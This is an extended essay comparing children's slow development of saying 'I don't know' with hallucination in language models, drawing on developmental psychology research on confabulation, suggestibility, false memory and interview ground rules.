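# Why Children Learn Slowly Not to Make Unsupported Claims, and What This Suggests for Training Truthful Language Models

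## What counts as an unsupported claim

Young children often answer questions they have no way of answering, and they take years to learn to say "I don't know" reliably. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce fluent statements that they have no basis for. Psychologists have written about this habit in children since at least the 1920s, and engineers have spent the past several years trying to train it out of models. Some writers now compare the two and ask whether we can learn anything about training truthful models from children's slow progress.

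Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2004), in *Indicating when you do not know the answer*, had 149 children aged five to nine watch a staged event and then questioned them about it. Half the questions were about details the children had no information on, so the only correct answer was "don't know". Some children answered anyway, more often when the question called for only a yes or no. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from a language model in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Even without knowing that Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, a reader can tell that at least two of these dates were wrong.

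### The definition

An unsupported claim is a statement that a speaker presents as true without adequate grounds, whether or not it turns out to be true. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* describes an experiment in which an adult hides one of three toy animals in a box while a child sits at a clear or blurred window. A second adult, who can win a reward by identifying the animal, then turns to the child for help. If the child can't tell anything about the animal through the blurred window and simply names one of the three, the child will be right about a third of the time, but the correct claims will have no more support than the incorrect ones.

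Suppose the child watches through the clear window as a duck goes into the box, and the adult then secretly swaps it for something else. If the child says "the duck," the answer is false, but the child had good reason to give it. This honest mistake does not count as an unsupported claim.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards of machine speech, draws the line for machines in nearly the same place. Evans and colleagues would penalise only "negligent" falsehoods, meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. They think it would be unfair to penalise a system if everything available to it suggested the statement was true. They set no general threshold for what is acceptable, and they allow that a statement more than 50% likely to be true may still fail if its wording suggests far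 more confidence than the evidence supports.

### Pretence, lies, guesses and bullshit

Pretence is saying or acting out what one knows is not so, without meaning anyone to believe it. It is usually easy to tell from sincere speech, but the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget describes an unclear case in *The Child's Conception of the World* (1929). A child who thinks he is alone asks a roller whether it has flattened all the big stones. He may be playing, or he may believe the machine can hear him, and Piaget thought nobody could tell which from that one remark.

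A liar has the answer, or thinks he does, and says something else. Strictly speaking, he also lacks grounds for what he says, but it is more useful to keep "unsupported claim" for speakers who do not have the answer. Evans and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a company's spokesperson tells the public something that she believes but other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied, but the spokesperson has not, and if she had good reason to trust her employer, her statement was an honest mistake. For machines, Evans and colleagues drop belief and intention from the definition of a lie. They count any false statement that is strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth.

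Confabulation is filling a gap in memory or knowledge with invented content, without intent to deceive. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on confabulation in everyday life, describes Henry, whose memory is poor after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry has been married for thirty years and has four children. He sincerely says that he has been married for four months, and when someone asks how he can already have four children, he says that he adopted them. His claim about the length of his marriage is clearly unsupported. The adoption claim is harder to classify, because it is a sensible inference from what Henry believes. It still counts as unsupported, because a conclusion is no better supported than its premise.

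Someone who says "maybe the duck, I'm not sure" has made an acknowledged guess, which claims very little. Such guesses can be hard to recognize because people acknowledge them in many ways. *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others* reports that young children overstated their knowledge when an adult asked them whether they knew, but when they had to inform another person, they conveyed their ignorance more accurately, either by declining or by gesturing uncertainty. If a child says "duck" with a shrug, a transcript that records only the words will make the guess look like a claim.

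Instructions can also make it unclear whether an answer counts as a claim. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* describes the forced confabulation procedure, in which children and adults watch a film clip and must then answer every question about it, guessing where necessary. Some questions are about things the clip never showed, such as what a thief took when there was no theft. The procedure's name is a little misleading, because people who guess on instruction are not claiming anything at that moment.

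In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) uses "bullshit" for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose and may well be right. Whether a claim is unsupported depends on the speaker's grounds rather than his attitude, so a witness who badly wants to be accurate can still make an unsupported claim.

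Frankfurt's own example is hard to classify. Fania Pascal, recovering from a tonsil operation, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog, and he replied in disgust that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. He was right that she had no grounds for a claim about how such a dog feels, but most listeners would say she was not making one. Frankfurt also observes that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances make people talk about what they do not know, as many interviews with five-year-olds do.

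### Piaget's five types of answer

Piaget asked children where the sun, dreams and rivers come from. He needed to know which replies showed what a child thought, so he sorted them into five types according to how each answer arose.

Piaget calls a child's reply an *answer at random* when the question does not interest the child or is beyond the child's understanding. A child too young to add, asked what three and three make, says 4, or 10, or 100. In discussing such answers, he remarks that a child seldom gives no answer and "prefers inventing one to remaining silent".

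In *romancing*, the child invents an answer that they don't really believe, or believe only because they have said it. Piaget quotes a child who asked aloud why bears have four feet and immediately answered that they had been naughty and God had punished them. In a *suggested conviction*, the child takes the answer from the wording or sequence of the questions, or just tries to satisfy the examiner. A child who has agreed that a fish and a bird are alive will tend to say the same of the clouds and the wind.

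The remaining two types involve thought. A *liberated conviction* is an answer the child reasons out on the spot, from its own ideas, when asked a new question. Piaget dropped a stone into a half-full glass and asked why the water rose, and all the children under nine said it was because the stone was heavy. A *spontaneous conviction* is one the child had reached before anyone asked. When asked what the sun does while they are out walking, children of six to eight say without hesitation that it follows them.

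The claims about the heavy stone and the following sun are both wrong, but the child has some evidence for them, having seen heavy things push other things about and the sun appear to keep pace. How adequate this evidence is is debatable, but it is certainly better than the grounds for "100". Piaget was studying children's beliefs, so he discarded random and suggested answers and treated romancing with caution. The answers he discarded are the interesting ones for the study of unsupported claims.

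He found romancing the most difficult type and left open what it is. He thought that a child over eight who romances is mostly making fun of the psychologist to get out of a dull question, which is pretence. Children of four or five often partly believe what they invent, which is much closer to confabulation. Sometimes a romance also preserves the remains of a belief the child is giving up.

Contradicting the child helps to separate the types. A child will give up a suggested answer if the examiner waits a little and suggests the opposite, while a child who is romancing resists and elaborates all the more. But Piaget held that romancing is very hard to recognise in a single case and can be detected only by questioning many children. The whole scheme depends on the examiner's judgement, which he estimated takes at least a year of daily practice to acquire.

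### "Hallucination" or "confabulation"

A plausible falsehood produced by a language model is usually called a *hallucination*. Psychiatrists have objected to the term because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. In *ChatGPT*, an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia*, Robin Emsley (2023) describes asking the chatbot for literature on antipsychotic drugs and the thalamus, a brain structure. It supplied five references. The first was a real study on a different subject, and Emsley could not trace three of the other four. Emsley calls these fabrications and falsifications, or confabulations if one assumes no malice.

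Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" because it describes making things up without recognising them as false and doesn't suggest consciousness. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that the word is kinder to people with mental illness and covers what healthy people do when they retell a story.

Healthy people make unsupported claims rather convincingly. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) collects human-made falsehoods by having people answer questions whose answers they do not know. In a reply about American retirement accounts, one person invented a flat 15% tax on withdrawals and used the right kind of financial terms throughout.

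"Confabulation" is also misleading. It suggests someone whose memory has a gap but otherwise works, and who sincerely believes what they fill the gap with. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) accept the word but say the likeness is in outward behaviour, since a language model has no memory of events it has lived through and works by predicting likely text. The word also makes a false answer sound like a special episode, although the same prediction produces the true answers. On these grounds, one could argue that everything a model produces, including true statements, is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. De Boer and colleagues would not apply "confabulation" to a model that repeats an error from its training data. Such a model is merely misinformed, much like the child who saw the duck go in.

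Technical writers use "confabulation" in incompatible ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes the wrong one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use the same word for errors that no rephrasing or change of settings will correct. They would call the sotorasib error a "semantic illusion", because the model can sometimes get the answer right.

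Kim and colleagues also audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. It therefore seems best to keep "hallucination" as the ordinary label while remembering that it is narrower than "unsupported claim" in one respect. A model that correctly guesses a birthday has made an unsupported claim but has not hallucinated.

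### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and abstention

Evans and colleagues define truthfulness and honesty as two conditions on whatever a speaker states:

- Truthful: if the speaker states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the speaker states S, then the speaker believes S.

Honesty in the fuller sense includes stating a belief with the confidence one has in it. Henry is honest about his marriage but not truthful. Evans and colleagues would hold machines to a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because it is unclear what a machine believes, and partly because a rule of honesty could reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods. Piaget's romancer, who comes to believe a story by telling it, would satisfy a rule of honesty in this way.

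Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days she gives an 80% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Someone can be calibrated without knowing much. A child who gives each of the three animals a one-in-three chance of being in the box is perfectly calibrated, even though she has no idea which one is there.

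Abstention is declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Evans and colleagues point out that a speaker who never says anything is trivially truthful and honest. Abstention therefore has to be judged together with the answers a speaker does give. Abstaining at the right moments requires some *metacognition*, which is monitoring one's own knowledge and using the result to decide what to do or say. *Source monitoring* is the related skill of keeping track of whether one saw, was told, inferred or imagined something.

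### How a language model learns

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers that turn text into probabilities for what comes next. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and a program adjusts the numbers to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting "base model" can continue almost any text, including a sentence about a stranger's birthday. In *post-training*, developers shape how the model answers by giving it examples of good replies and rewarding those of its own replies that people or automatic graders prefer. One of their aims is often to reduce hallucination.

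Young children answer many questions whether or not they have grounds for an answer, and they reliably say "I don't know" only after years of growth and correction. Language models are similarly ready to answer after pretraining. If the comparison holds, they too will need long and deliberate correction before they reliably hold back claims they cannot support.

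## Fantasy and false memory in childhood

Most children can tell an imagined thing from a real one by the age of three or four. They take much longer to become reliable at remembering, a week later, whether they saw something happen, imagined it or heard about it from someone else. With some kinds of material, they get worse at this as they grow up, and adults make more mistakes than six-year-olds.

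### Pretence and reality

Piaget thought that children under seven or eight hardly separate what they invent from what they believe. His evidence came mostly from conversations with children. When he asked about dreams, for example, five- and six-year-olds tended to say that a dream comes from outside and takes place in the bedroom, in front of them.

Children did better when later researchers asked easier questions. Henry Wellman and David Estes (1986), in *Early Understanding of Mental Entities*, told three- to five-year-olds about one boy who has a biscuit and another who is only thinking about a biscuit, then asked which boy could touch or eat his biscuit. Even the three-year-olds mostly got this right. Wording may explain part of the disagreement with Piaget. "Where is the dream?" implies that a dream is somewhere, and a child who replies "in the room" may just be going along with the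 question. If so, some of Piaget's evidence would consist of what he himself called suggested convictions.

Children understand pretence earlier still. In a study by Paul Harris and Robert Kavanaugh, *Young Children's Understanding of Pretense* (1993), a toy animal tipped imaginary tea over another toy. Two-year-olds could say that the second toy was now wet, and would dry it. Imaginary companions seem to be pretence too. Marjorie Taylor and colleagues (2004) found that 65% of children had had one by the age of seven. Taylor also reports that children describing an invisible friend to an interviewer often point out that the friend is only pretend, presumably because the interviewer seems confused about this.

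Preschool children can pretend, but many still don't understand that pretending to be something requires having it in mind. Angeline Lillard (1993), in *Young Children's Conceptualization of Pretense*, introduced children to Moe, a troll who hops like a kangaroo but has never heard of kangaroos. Most four-year-olds said that Moe was pretending to be a kangaroo.

Imagining something can also affect how children behave. In *Monsters, Ghosts and Witches*, Harris, Brown and colleagues (1991) showed four- and six-year-olds an empty box and asked them to imagine either a rabbit or a monster inside it. The children agreed that the creature was make-believe, but when the experimenter left the room, many touched or opened the box. Many also admitted afterwards that they had wondered whether something was inside.

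These children may not have been confused. A child who is bored waiting beside a closed box might look inside anyway, and adults who don't believe in ghosts can feel uneasy after a ghost story. Jacqueline Woolley and Katrina Phelps (1994), in *Young Children's Practical Reasoning about Imagination*, tried a more practical test. Children imagined an object in a box, then a stranger came in who needed an object of that kind. The children generally did not offer her the imaginary one. This test is more relevant to unsupported claims than peeking is, because the stranger would have relied on what the child told her.

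Belief in fantastic beings lasts longer. Most four-year-olds believe in Santa Claus, and by the age of eight only a minority do. The adults whom children have most reason to trust tell them that Santa exists, and the presents arrive, so it would be unfair to count this belief as a failure to separate fantasy from reality. *A Visit from the Candy Witch* (Woolley, Boerger and Markman, 2004) describes a study in which preschoolers were told that a made-up witch would come at Halloween and swap their sweets for a toy. Some of the parents secretly made the swap. Many children believed in the witch. Among the older preschoolers, those whose parents had made the swap believed more strongly than the others, which is a sensible response to evidence.

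Children give up Santa Claus at about seven or eight, but they learn the basic distinction between imagined and real things several years earlier. So when a five-year-old answers a question whose answer she can't know, it is probably not because she can't tell her own inventions from facts.

### Invented answers that become memories

A child can know that she is making something up and later remember it as real. To avoid this, she has to keep track of where the idea came from, a skill called source monitoring that develops slowly. According to *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* (2023), a review from a child-witness laboratory at Cornell University, source monitoring generally improves from early childhood into young adulthood and then declines from about age 50. Brain maturation may partly explain the improvement. *True and False Memories in Children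 and Adults* (Schacter, Kagan and Leichtman, 1995) compares confabulation in young children with that in adults who have frontal-lobe damage.

Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza introduced the forced confabulation procedure in *Memorial Consequences of Forced Confabulation* (1998) to study what happens to invented answers. Six- and seven-year-olds, eight- to ten-year-olds and college students watched a nine-minute clip from the film *Looking for Miracles* that included a birthday celebration, a boat trip and an altercation. An interviewer then asked them about the clip, including some questions about things that clearly never happened in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, while a control group had to answer honestly and only when certain.

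A week later, the participants took a source test, in which they said whether they remembered discussing each detail in the interview and whether they remembered seeing it in the film. People in all three age groups remembered seeing some of the things they had knowingly invented. The effect was considerably smaller in the students than in the children. In *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect*, Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2023) judge from the published graph that it was also larger in the younger children than in the older ones.

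The interviewer's reaction also matters. In a 2001 study, Zaragoza and colleagues made college students invent answers, then either confirmed them ("That's right") or gave a neutral "O.K." After a week, the students who had heard a confirmation had more false memories of what they had invented and were more confident in them. Some of these effects persisted after one to two months. The participants were adults, so the study doesn't show whether children are more sensitive to such praise, but a friendly adult who approves of a child's guess could plausibly help turn it into a memory.

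Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2014), in *The Development of Differential Mnemonic Effects of False Denials and Forced Confabulations*, ran a similar experiment with 170 children and adults. The participants watched a video in which an electrician steals things from an empty house. An experimenter then asked them some questions about real details and three about details that weren't there, such as what pet was in the living room. One group had to answer every question, another could decline, and a third had to deny whatever the question implied. A week later, a different experimenter told them all that the first had mistakenly asked about things that were not in the video.

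Even after this warning, six- to eight-year-olds who had been required to answer remembered seeing an average of 1.67 of the three false details, compared with 0.75 for children of the same age who could decline. Among ten- to twelve-year-olds and adults, being required to answer made no reliable difference. Ackil and Zaragoza had also found that the youngest children were the most susceptible, but they found some effect at every age.

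Riesthuis and colleagues pooled 12 studies with 1,387 participants. They measured the effect with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation:

*g* = (average of forced group − average of comparison group) / pooled standard deviation

The overall effect was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.00). An effect of this size means that if you pick one person at random from each group, the one who had to answer will have reported more invented details about two times in three. However, the studies varied so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.84 and 2.05.

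Riesthuis and colleagues predicted a larger effect in children than in adults, but did not find a reliable difference. The estimate was 0.76 for children and 0.53 for adults, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14), and the children's interval, from −0.01 to 1.53, just included zero. This is weak evidence that children and adults are equally susceptible. The children's estimate came from only three studies, with 231 children, and did not include Ackil and Zaragoza's data. The analysis also treated everyone under 18 as a single group, which would hide any difference in susceptibility between six-year-olds and eleven-year-olds.

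The comparison groups also differed. Three studies used people who could have said "I don't know" but chose to invent an answer. These volunteers held on to their inventions more than people who had to invent one (*g* = −0.36), plausibly because they already half believed them. Comparisons with ordinary controls gave a large effect in the expected direction (0.87). Riesthuis and colleagues consider the comparison with volunteers unfair, because the original researchers had dropped the participants who declined to answer. Most people in the comparisons with volunteers were adults, which lowers the adult average, so we can conclude little even from the gap between 0.76 and 0.53.

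Another problem with the procedure is that asking what pet was in the living room implies that there was a pet. In two studies with suitable control groups, people who never had to invent anything were still more likely to accept details an interviewer had already asked about than new ones. Some of the "forced confabulation effect" therefore probably comes from the question and would occur even if the participant said nothing.

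### Suggestions from other people

Many more studies have tested how age affects suggestibility. Ceci and Bruck (1993), in *Suggestibility of the Child Witness*, counted 18 experiments that compared preschoolers with older children or adults, and the preschoolers were more suggestible in 15 of them. The count shows the direction of the difference but not its size. Otgaar, Howe and colleagues (2016), in *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions*, later found 29 articles that used the standard misinformation procedure, in which people witness an event, hear something false about it and then take a memory test. Most of these articles also reported that suggestibility fell with age.

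Some of this could be politeness, since a three-year-old may agree with an adult without believing them. Her report would then be wrong even though her memory was accurate. Ceci and colleagues addressed this in experiments from 1987 comparing three- and four-year-olds with children of up to twelve. They found that social pressure mattered, but false suggestions still impaired the youngest children's memories in two experiments that reduced it. The Cornell review presents this as evidence that suggestions can change the memory itself.

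Expectations about a person can lead children to make more false reports. For *The effects of stereotypes and suggestions on preschoolers' reports*, Leichtman and Ceci (1995) told preschoolers in advance about a clumsy man called Sam Stone. Sam then visited their school and did no damage. Interviewers later asked leading questions, such as whether Sam had dirtied a teddy bear on purpose or by accident. Three- and four-year-olds made many more false reports that fitted Sam's reputation than older preschoolers did. Children who had heard nothing about Sam's clumsiness and were asked neutral questions rarely accused him of anything.

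The age difference in suggestibility isn't inevitable. The Cornell review describes work by Chae and colleagues in which younger children who were securely attached to their mothers were no more suggestible than older ones about a distressing event. But such exceptions are fairly rare, and for ordinary suggestive questioning, the decline in suggestibility from the preschool years onwards is among the best-supported findings in this literature.

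### When older children and adults do worse

However, false memories that come from understanding what something means become more common with age. In the usual test, participants study a list of related words, then try to recall them or pick them out from others. *Working Memory Beats Age* gives the example of *sick*, *nurse* and *medicine*, which are all related to *doctor*, a word that is not on the list. Many adults will confidently remember *doctor*, but younger children make this mistake less often.

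One explanation is Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's *fuzzy-trace theory*, in which people store an experience in two forms, a *verbatim* trace of the details and a *gist* trace of the meaning. An adult who hears the list stores some of the words and also a gist such as "medical things". Later, if she can't clearly recall the words, she may fall back on the gist, which *doctor* fits. A six-year-old is less likely to notice what the words have in common, so she has less of a gist to mislead her. In a rival account, *associative-activation theory*, hearing *nurse* automatically brings *doctor* to mind, and these links become stronger and faster as children learn more. Both theories predict that this kind of false memory should increase with age.

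False memories from these word lists become more common as children get older, a pattern psychologists call a *developmental reversal*. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm*, a systematic review of research on such lists, describes an experiment in which eleven-year-olds had more false memories than six-year-olds, both immediately and two or three days later.

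Reversals also occur with stories and pictures. The Cornell review describes a study in which four- and nine-year-olds heard a story about a class trip to a zoo. The nine-year-olds, who could sort animals into classes such as predators, were more likely to report predators that had not been in the story. In another study, children saw a photograph of a waiter mopping up water beside a customer's table. Older children were more likely to falsely remember also seeing a photograph of the customer spilling it.

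In their 2016 experiments, Otgaar and colleagues also reversed the age trend for suggestions. Adults first named things they associated with a pistol in a cafeteria robbery, such as a perpetrator, a hat and a black jacket. The researchers then filmed a robbery that included these things but no pistol. Six- and seven-year-olds, eleven- and twelve-year-olds and adults watched the film and heard false information about related details that were not in it. The older children and adults accepted more of this information than the youngest children did. The result was the same in a second experiment that added four- to six-year-olds, and in two more with a different video.

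These researchers designed their films to produce a reversal, so the results don't show how often reversals happen in real interviews. They do show that the usual decline in false memories with age depends on the material. *Developmental Reversals in False Memory* criticizes courts that have treated the decline as settled science, and the evidence supports the paper on this point.

The adult who remembers *doctor*, however, has drawn a reasonable conclusion about what was probably on the list and mistaken it for a memory. She has no sign of where the word came from. In Piaget's terms, her error is closer to a liberated conviction than to an answer at random, such as the child's claim that three and three make 100.

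### How the question is put

When children simply tell an interviewer what happened, they usually say less than adults would, but what they say is generally accurate. They also invent little when answering specific questions, if the questions are open-ended and the interviewer lets them say they don't know. Mastroberardino and Vredeveldt (2014), in *Eye-closure increases children's memory accuracy for visual material*, showed a film of a theft to 120 children aged eight to eleven and asked each child 18 open-ended questions about it. They told the children to say "don't know" rather than guess. Only 2–3% of the answers were confabulations, and another 9% were "don't know".

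But the children were not especially accurate. About 18% of their answers about what they had seen were wrong, as were 11% of their answers about what they had heard. Distraction made the visual errors much more common. When words appeared on a screen or played aloud during the interview, 26% of answers about what the children had seen were wrong, compared with 8% when they closed their eyes. Confabulations stayed rare in every condition. It seems that a child can remember an event poorly, and make a fair number of mistakes about it, without inventing much.

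This result can't be compared directly with the forced confabulation experiments, because the questions were about things the film did show and none of the children was younger than eight. But Eric's six- to eight-year-old witnesses had more than twice as many false memories when they had to answer as when they could decline, so the instructions matter at younger ages too. A researcher's estimate of how often children make things up will depend heavily on whether they are allowed to say "I don't know".

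### Which declines are well established

The best-supported decline with age is in children's readiness to accept false suggestions, and preschoolers are the most vulnerable. Dozens of studies have found this decline, and the main exceptions involve unusual circumstances or suggestions that fit the meaning of the event especially well. There is also good evidence that children get better at source monitoring, which plausibly explains much of the decline.

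Young children are probably more prone than adults to come to believe answers they had to invent, though this is less certain. Two experiments with suitable age groups found this, and the pooled analysis was too small to contradict them. Little evidence supports Piaget's broader idea that children cannot separate invention from truth before age seven. False memories based on meaning become more common with age. A ten-year-old is therefore harder to sway by suggestion than a four-year-old, but she also knows enough about the world to fill a gap in her memory with something convincing.

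## How children answer questions they cannot answer, and what training changes

In 1980, the psychologists Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions that make no sense, such as "Is milk bigger than water?" and "Is red heavier than yellow?" The children answered nearly all of them, and hardly any asked what the adult meant. Hughes and Grieve warned other psychologists that a child's answer to an ordinary test question therefore doesn't prove that she understood it.

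Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2000), in *Do children try to answer nonsensical questions?*, tested whether five- to eight-year-olds answer such questions because they don't notice anything odd. Most of the children could recognise nonsense when asked to look for it, but had tried to answer it anyway. Half of the nonsensical questions were closed, calling for a yes or a no ("Is a box louder than a knee?"), and half were open ("Where do circles live?"). The children tried to answer three-quarters of the closed questions but only a few of the open ones. Three weeks later, the researchers asked the same children which questions had been sensible and which had been silly, and the children were nearly always right. They judged 92% of the nonsensical closed questions to be silly, according to Earhart, La Rooy and colleagues (2014), in *An Examination of “Don't Know” Responses in Forensic Interviews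 with Children*.

All the closed questions in that first experiment compared two things, which might have encouraged the children to answer. A second experiment ruled this out, because children answered nonsensical closed questions just as readily when the questions involved no comparison.

Some of these answers may not have been unsupported claims. A child who says that a box is not louder than a knee may mean that neither makes any noise, which is a good reason. Nonsensical questions therefore probably exaggerate the problem. A better test is what researchers call an *unanswerable question*, a sensible question about something the child has had no chance to find out.

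### Yes-or-no questions

In *Interviewing children and adults*, Waterman, Blades and Spencer (2001) told two short stories to 128 children aged five to nine and to 23 adults, then asked questions about them. The stories contained the answers to half of the questions, and both children and adults got nearly all of these right. The other half asked about details that the stories left out. When an unanswerable question began with a word such as "what" or "who" (a *wh-question*), most children and adults correctly said that they didn't know. When it called for a yes or no, most of the children gave one, as did just over a fifth of the adults.

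Suppose a child hears a story about a girl's day at the beach that never mentions lunch. To answer "What did she have for lunch?", the child has to come up with a food, and finding none in her memory of the story is a fairly clear sign that she doesn't know. "Did she have a sandwich for lunch?" already contains a possible answer, so the child can say yes or no without searching her memory. Brubacher, Poole and Dickinson (2015) give roughly this explanation in *The use of ground rules in investigative interviews with children*. They suggest that a child needs stronger metacognition to say "I don't know" to a closed question, because she has to stop and check her own knowledge when a ready-made response is available.

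If this is right, children should also guess at wh-questions when a few stock answers come easily to mind, as "red" might when a child doesn't know what colour a car was. McWilliams, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Don't know responding in young maltreated children*, found this with four- to seven-year-olds who had watched videos. The children guessed more often when asked for a colour or a number than when asked for other details.

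Adding another option to a closed question doesn't help much. In *The Effect of a Something Else*, London, Hall and Lytle (2022) interviewed 94 three- to five-year-olds a week after an event that involved some harmless touching. Half the children chose between two alternatives, and the others could also choose "something else". The extra option affected accuracy only when neither alternative was correct. It made no difference on unanswerable questions, presumably because "something else" is still an answer, and a child with no information has no more reason to choose it than the other two.

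Yes-or-no questions are very common in the interviews where guessing does the most harm. *Young children's response tendencies toward yes-no questions concerning actions* cites a review in which 64% of the questions that American child protection workers asked young children were yes-or-no questions. In a study of English police interviews, about 40% of the questions to four- to seven-year-olds were closed. A guess at a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time and sounds exactly like an answer from memory.

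Children also take into account what the interviewer knows. In the 2004 staged-event experiment by Waterman and colleagues, the interviewer either watched the event with the children or was absent. The children were more likely to say "I don't know" to the unanswerable questions when the interviewer had been absent. This fits how adults usually talk to young children. A parent who points at a picture and asks "What kind of animal is this?" already knows the answer and wants the child to try. Young children are less used to questions from someone who needs the information, and may not realise that a guess could mislead that person.

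In the same experiment, eight-year-olds gave more correct responses than six-year-olds, and so were more likely to admit uncertainty when they should have, according to *Children's uncertain responses when testifying about alleged sexual abuse in Scottish courts*. But after reviewing earlier experiments, Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013) conclude that adults as well as children often give a definite answer to an unanswerable question, provided the question is reasonably plausible.

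### When an adult asks again

Young children often change their answer if an adult repeats the question, even when the adult gives no hint that it was wrong. In one experiment, children as young as four changed more than a quarter of their answers, and their accuracy fell. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, argue that the children are drawing a sensible conclusion about the adult, rather than forgetting their first answer or never having had much of a view.

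They began with recordings of mothers talking at home with children between two and six. Among the answers that the mothers followed up, the researchers could check 84 against the facts. The mothers responded to 92% of the correct answers with some kind of approval and to the other 8% with a neutral query, such as asking the question again. They never met a wrong answer with approval. They said that 65% of the wrong answers were wrong, and met the remaining 35% with a neutral query. So a neutral query is a sign that the answer was wrong, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

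P(wrong | query) / P(right | query) = [P(query | wrong) / P(query | right)] × [P(wrong) / P(right)]

For a child who has guessed between two equally likely options, the last term is 1, and the odds that she was wrong are about 0.35 to 0.08, or about four times in five. The estimate rests on only a dozen queries, so the exact figure is unreliable, but switching would be a bad idea only if the estimate were far off.

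This reasoning works only if the adult knows the answer. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore had four- and five-year-olds guess which of two cups hid a sticker. The experimenter either looked inside the cups first or told the child she hadn't looked. After the child guessed, the experimenter asked in a neutral tone whether that was the child's final guess. In the first experiment, 14 of 22 children switched cups when the experimenter knew the answer, compared with 7 of 22 when she didn't. In the second, the numbers were 12 of 18 and 6 of 18.

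Both experiments were small and used one-sided significance tests. With two-sided tests, each result would fall just short of the usual threshold. But across the two experiments, 26 of 40 children switched for a knowledgeable adult and 13 of 40 for an ignorant one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A third experiment with 72 children found the same pattern.

These children lost nothing by switching, since they had no idea where the sticker was. But a child who saw an event and remembers it correctly may give up a well-supported answer for an unsupported one. Telling her why the adult is asking again can help. In a 2004 study by Pauline Howie and colleagues, an interviewer explained that she was repeating questions because a sore hand had kept her from taking notes. Younger children who heard this switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often.

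### Telling children that they may say "I don't know"

People who interview child witnesses usually begin by telling the child some *ground rules*, such as to say "I don't know" instead of guessing and to correct the interviewer's mistakes. If children guess because they misunderstand what the adult wants, these instructions should help.

Waterman and Blades (2011), in *Helping children correctly say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions*, interviewed six- and eight-year-olds about an event they had taken part in at school, in their classroom. They told all the children they could say "I don't know", and reminded some of them that the interviewer had not been there and didn't know what had happened. Six-year-olds who heard the reminder correctly said "I don't know" to more of the unanswerable questions than those who didn't hear it, and they got just as many of the answerable ones right.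 The reminder made no difference to eight-year-olds, perhaps because they had already worked out that the interviewer didn't know what had happened.

In a second experiment, Waterman and Blades let some children describe the whole event in their own words before asking them any questions. These children said "I don't know" to more of the unanswerable yes-or-no questions, and the younger ones also answered more of the answerable questions correctly. Telling the story gave them no new information about what the interviewer wanted, but it may have helped them notice when a question was about something not in their memory of the event. So guessing at this age seems to have at least two causes, one social and one related to memory.

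Merely stating the "I don't know" rule does little for preschoolers. Brubacher and colleagues reviewed 15 experiments that gave the rule to only some of the children. In two of them, researchers simply stated it to children aged five and under, and it had no effect. In another, six- to ten-year-olds who heard a brief statement of the rule said "I don't know" more often but were no more accurate.

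More explicit teaching worked better, even with young children. In one experiment, three- to five-year-olds spent 20 minutes watching a fox puppet in situations where he ought to say "I don't know". When researchers later asked them about a film, these children said "I don't know" more often than untaught children and gave a higher proportion of correct responses. Other researchers gave children an example from the story they were about to discuss. If asked how old the grandmother was, the children should say "I don't know", because the story never gave her age. This also helped, and it took much less time.

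Brubacher and colleagues included only published work, so the review may make ground rules look more effective than they are.

Children can also learn to say "I don't know" too often. In a 1999 study by Susan Gee and colleagues, children aged nine to thirteen practised on questions such as "Is my middle name Barbara or Jane?", and the researchers praised them for saying "I don't know". In the interview afterwards, they made fewer errors than untrained children but also gave fewer correct answers. For a second experiment, the researchers added practice questions that the children could answer and encouraged them to do so. Errors fell again, this time without any loss of correct answers. Karen Saywitz and Susan Moan-Hardie had found the same problem with seven-year-olds a few years earlier and solved it in much the same way. Praising children for saying "I don't know" seems to teach them to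 say it in general, unless they are also encouraged to answer when they can.

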